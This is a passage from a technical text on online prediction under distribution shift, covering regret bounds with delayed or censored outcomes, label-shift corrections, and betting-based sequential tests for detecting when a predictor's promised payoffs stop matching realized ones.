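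For tasks with a limited number of situations and actions, they reduce the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. But the algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether an efficient one can achieve the same rate. The builder also has to provide a list that contains a correct model, although that model can leave much of the environment's behaviour unspecified.

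### Outcomes that arrive late

Delayed outcomes increase the bound on regret. Suppose each outcome arrives just before the prediction 100 rounds later. The builder can run 100 copies of Hedge in turn, so that each copy has its last outcome when it makes its next prediction. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, each copy makes 100 predictions and has a regret of at most 10.73. The total regret is at most 1,073, ten times the bound without a delay. In general, with this method, a constant delay of d rounds multiplies the bound by √d.

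Real delays vary. Farina and Perdomo cite a bound for a form of online gradient descent that grows with

√(T + d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T),

where d_t is the delay in round t, and d_t = 1 means that the outcome arrives before the next prediction. The method does not need to know the delays in advance. Regret per round still goes to zero if the sum of the delays grows more slowly than T². A few very late outcomes can matter as much as a short delay for all of them. If 1% of the outcomes in 10,000 rounds each take 5,000 rounds to arrive, the square root rises from 141 to about 721.

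The same bound applies to multicalibration. In Farina and Perdomo's reduction, the solver needs only the current mixture of tests, which a learner can provide before the latest outcomes arrive. The error on each test is therefore at most the learner's regret under delay plus the solver's error. Their example is a doctor who predicts a disease that only a later visit will confirm, while new patients keep arriving. The patients, outcomes and delays can follow any sequence, but the bound covers only tests of limited size that are weighted sums of known features.

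No algorithm can react to a shift before its effects become visible. In the two-action example with a delay of 300 rounds, a method that follows action a loses another 18 points after the switch before it receives any evidence against a. If the shift ends within those 300 rounds, the evidence arrives when action b is no longer the better choice.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Some outcomes never arrive because of what the predictor's user decided. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan. If its predictor wrongly predicts that a group of applicants is unlikely to repay, the bank rejects them and never discovers the mistake.

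Farina and Perdomo handle such censored outcomes by exploring. In each round, with a small probability γ, the method replaces its prediction with one that is sure to reveal the outcome. In the bank example, this would be a prediction high enough for the bank to grant the loan. The method learns only from these rounds and multiplies their losses by 1/γ, so on average they represent all rounds, including those with hidden outcomes.

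Frequent exploration causes more errors directly, while rare exploration makes the estimates noisier. With Hedge as the learner, the two costs are about equal when

γ = (ln(number of tests) / T)^(1/4),

and the total error is of order T^(3/4), compared with √T when all outcomes are visible. For 100 tests and 10,000 rounds, γ is about 0.15, and the error per round is about 0.29 times the largest possible error, before constants. The bank would have to grant about 1,500 exploratory loans regardless of risk for a guarantee that is still too weak to be of much use. After a million rounds, γ would be 0.05 and the error 0.09.

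The guarantee also needs stronger assumptions than before. First, at least one prediction must be known to reveal the outcome. Second, the opponent must choose each round's outcome before the method settles on its predictions for that round, whereas with visible outcomes the opponent can see the distribution of those predictions before choosing. An applicant whose chance of repayment depends on the size or terms of the loan offered would violate the second assumption.

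### When no outcomes arrive

Without outcomes, all the limits on what can be learned from unlabelled inputs apply. Baby and colleagues note that methods for data with few labels assume the shift has a particular structure, such as label shift.

In the earlier fever example, such an assumption lets the builder correct the predictor without new diagnoses. If 80% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people have a fever, an infection rate of q produces fever in a share 0.1 + 0.7q of the population. When 11.4% have a fever, the infection rate must therefore be 2%. But if a different illness raises the share of uninfected people with a fever to 17%, the same calculation gives an infection rate of about 12%, although the true rate is still 2%. The builder cannot distinguish this from a real rise in infections using the fever data alone.

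The builder can often pay to obtain some outcomes, for example through a laboratory test or an expert's check of an image. The builder should choose these cases at random. If staff check only the cases that look suspicious, they learn little about the cases that look normal, where an undetected shift does the most damage. With 400 randomly chosen outcomes from a stable period, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.07 for the average payoff at 95% confidence.

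### Comparing promised and realized payoffs

As outcomes arrive after deployment, the builder can check whether an ensemble's self-assessed payoff is still reliable by comparing the predicted payoffs with the ones the user received. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for this because it allows a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, so repeating it after every new case makes a false alarm almost certain in the long run.

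A test based on betting avoids this problem. The builder starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and, after each outcome, multiplies it by

1 + (predicted payoff − received payoff)/2.

The capital grows when the ensemble's predictions are too high. If the predictions are correct on average or too low, given everything that happened before, the expected capital never rises. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. The builder can therefore check the capital after every outcome, raise an alarm if it reaches 20, and stop at any time, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The pessimistic bettor in Appel and Kosoy's market uses the same kind of bet.

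In the two-action example, the ensemble predicts 0.6 for a. Under P, the capital is equally likely to rise or fall by 10% in each round. Under Q, it rises in 90% of rounds, and a test started at the shift typically detects it after about 40 rounds. Detection takes about 85 rounds if R2 makes up only 70% of cases, and about 600 if it makes up 55%. Smaller errors take longer to detect but do less harm per round.

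A bet that has run for long reacts more slowly to a shift, because its capital tends to shrink while the predictions are correct. After 10,000 rounds from P, the bet would need about 700 rounds from Q to trigger the alarm. To prevent this, the builder can start a new bet every 1,000 rounds and give the k-th bet an initial capital of 1/(k(k+1)). These initial amounts add up to at most 1, so the limit on false alarms still holds for their total capital. The eleventh bet, which starts just as the shift occurs, needs about 105 rounds.

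The test should allow for the margin in the original guarantee. If the self-assessed payoff may be wrong by 0.04 even without a shift, the builder subtracts 0.04 from each difference before betting. The builder can also run a separate bet for each event of interest, such as rainy days or the rounds when the ensemble recommends a certain asset. With 60 events, raising the threshold from 20 to 1,200 keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. Detecting an error as large as the one under Q then takes about 94 rounds within the event instead of 40.

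An alarm shows that the predicted payoff is too high, but not whether another action would be better. No alarm goes off when the prediction is correct but another action would be better. In the earlier example where dry days became common in R2, the ensemble correctly predicted a payoff of 0.5 for its own action, while action a would have earned 0.64. Detecting this requires a second bet that compares the ensemble's payoff with that of the alternative. An investor can make this comparison every day because the returns of all assets are public, but a driver would have to try the other road to learn its payoff.
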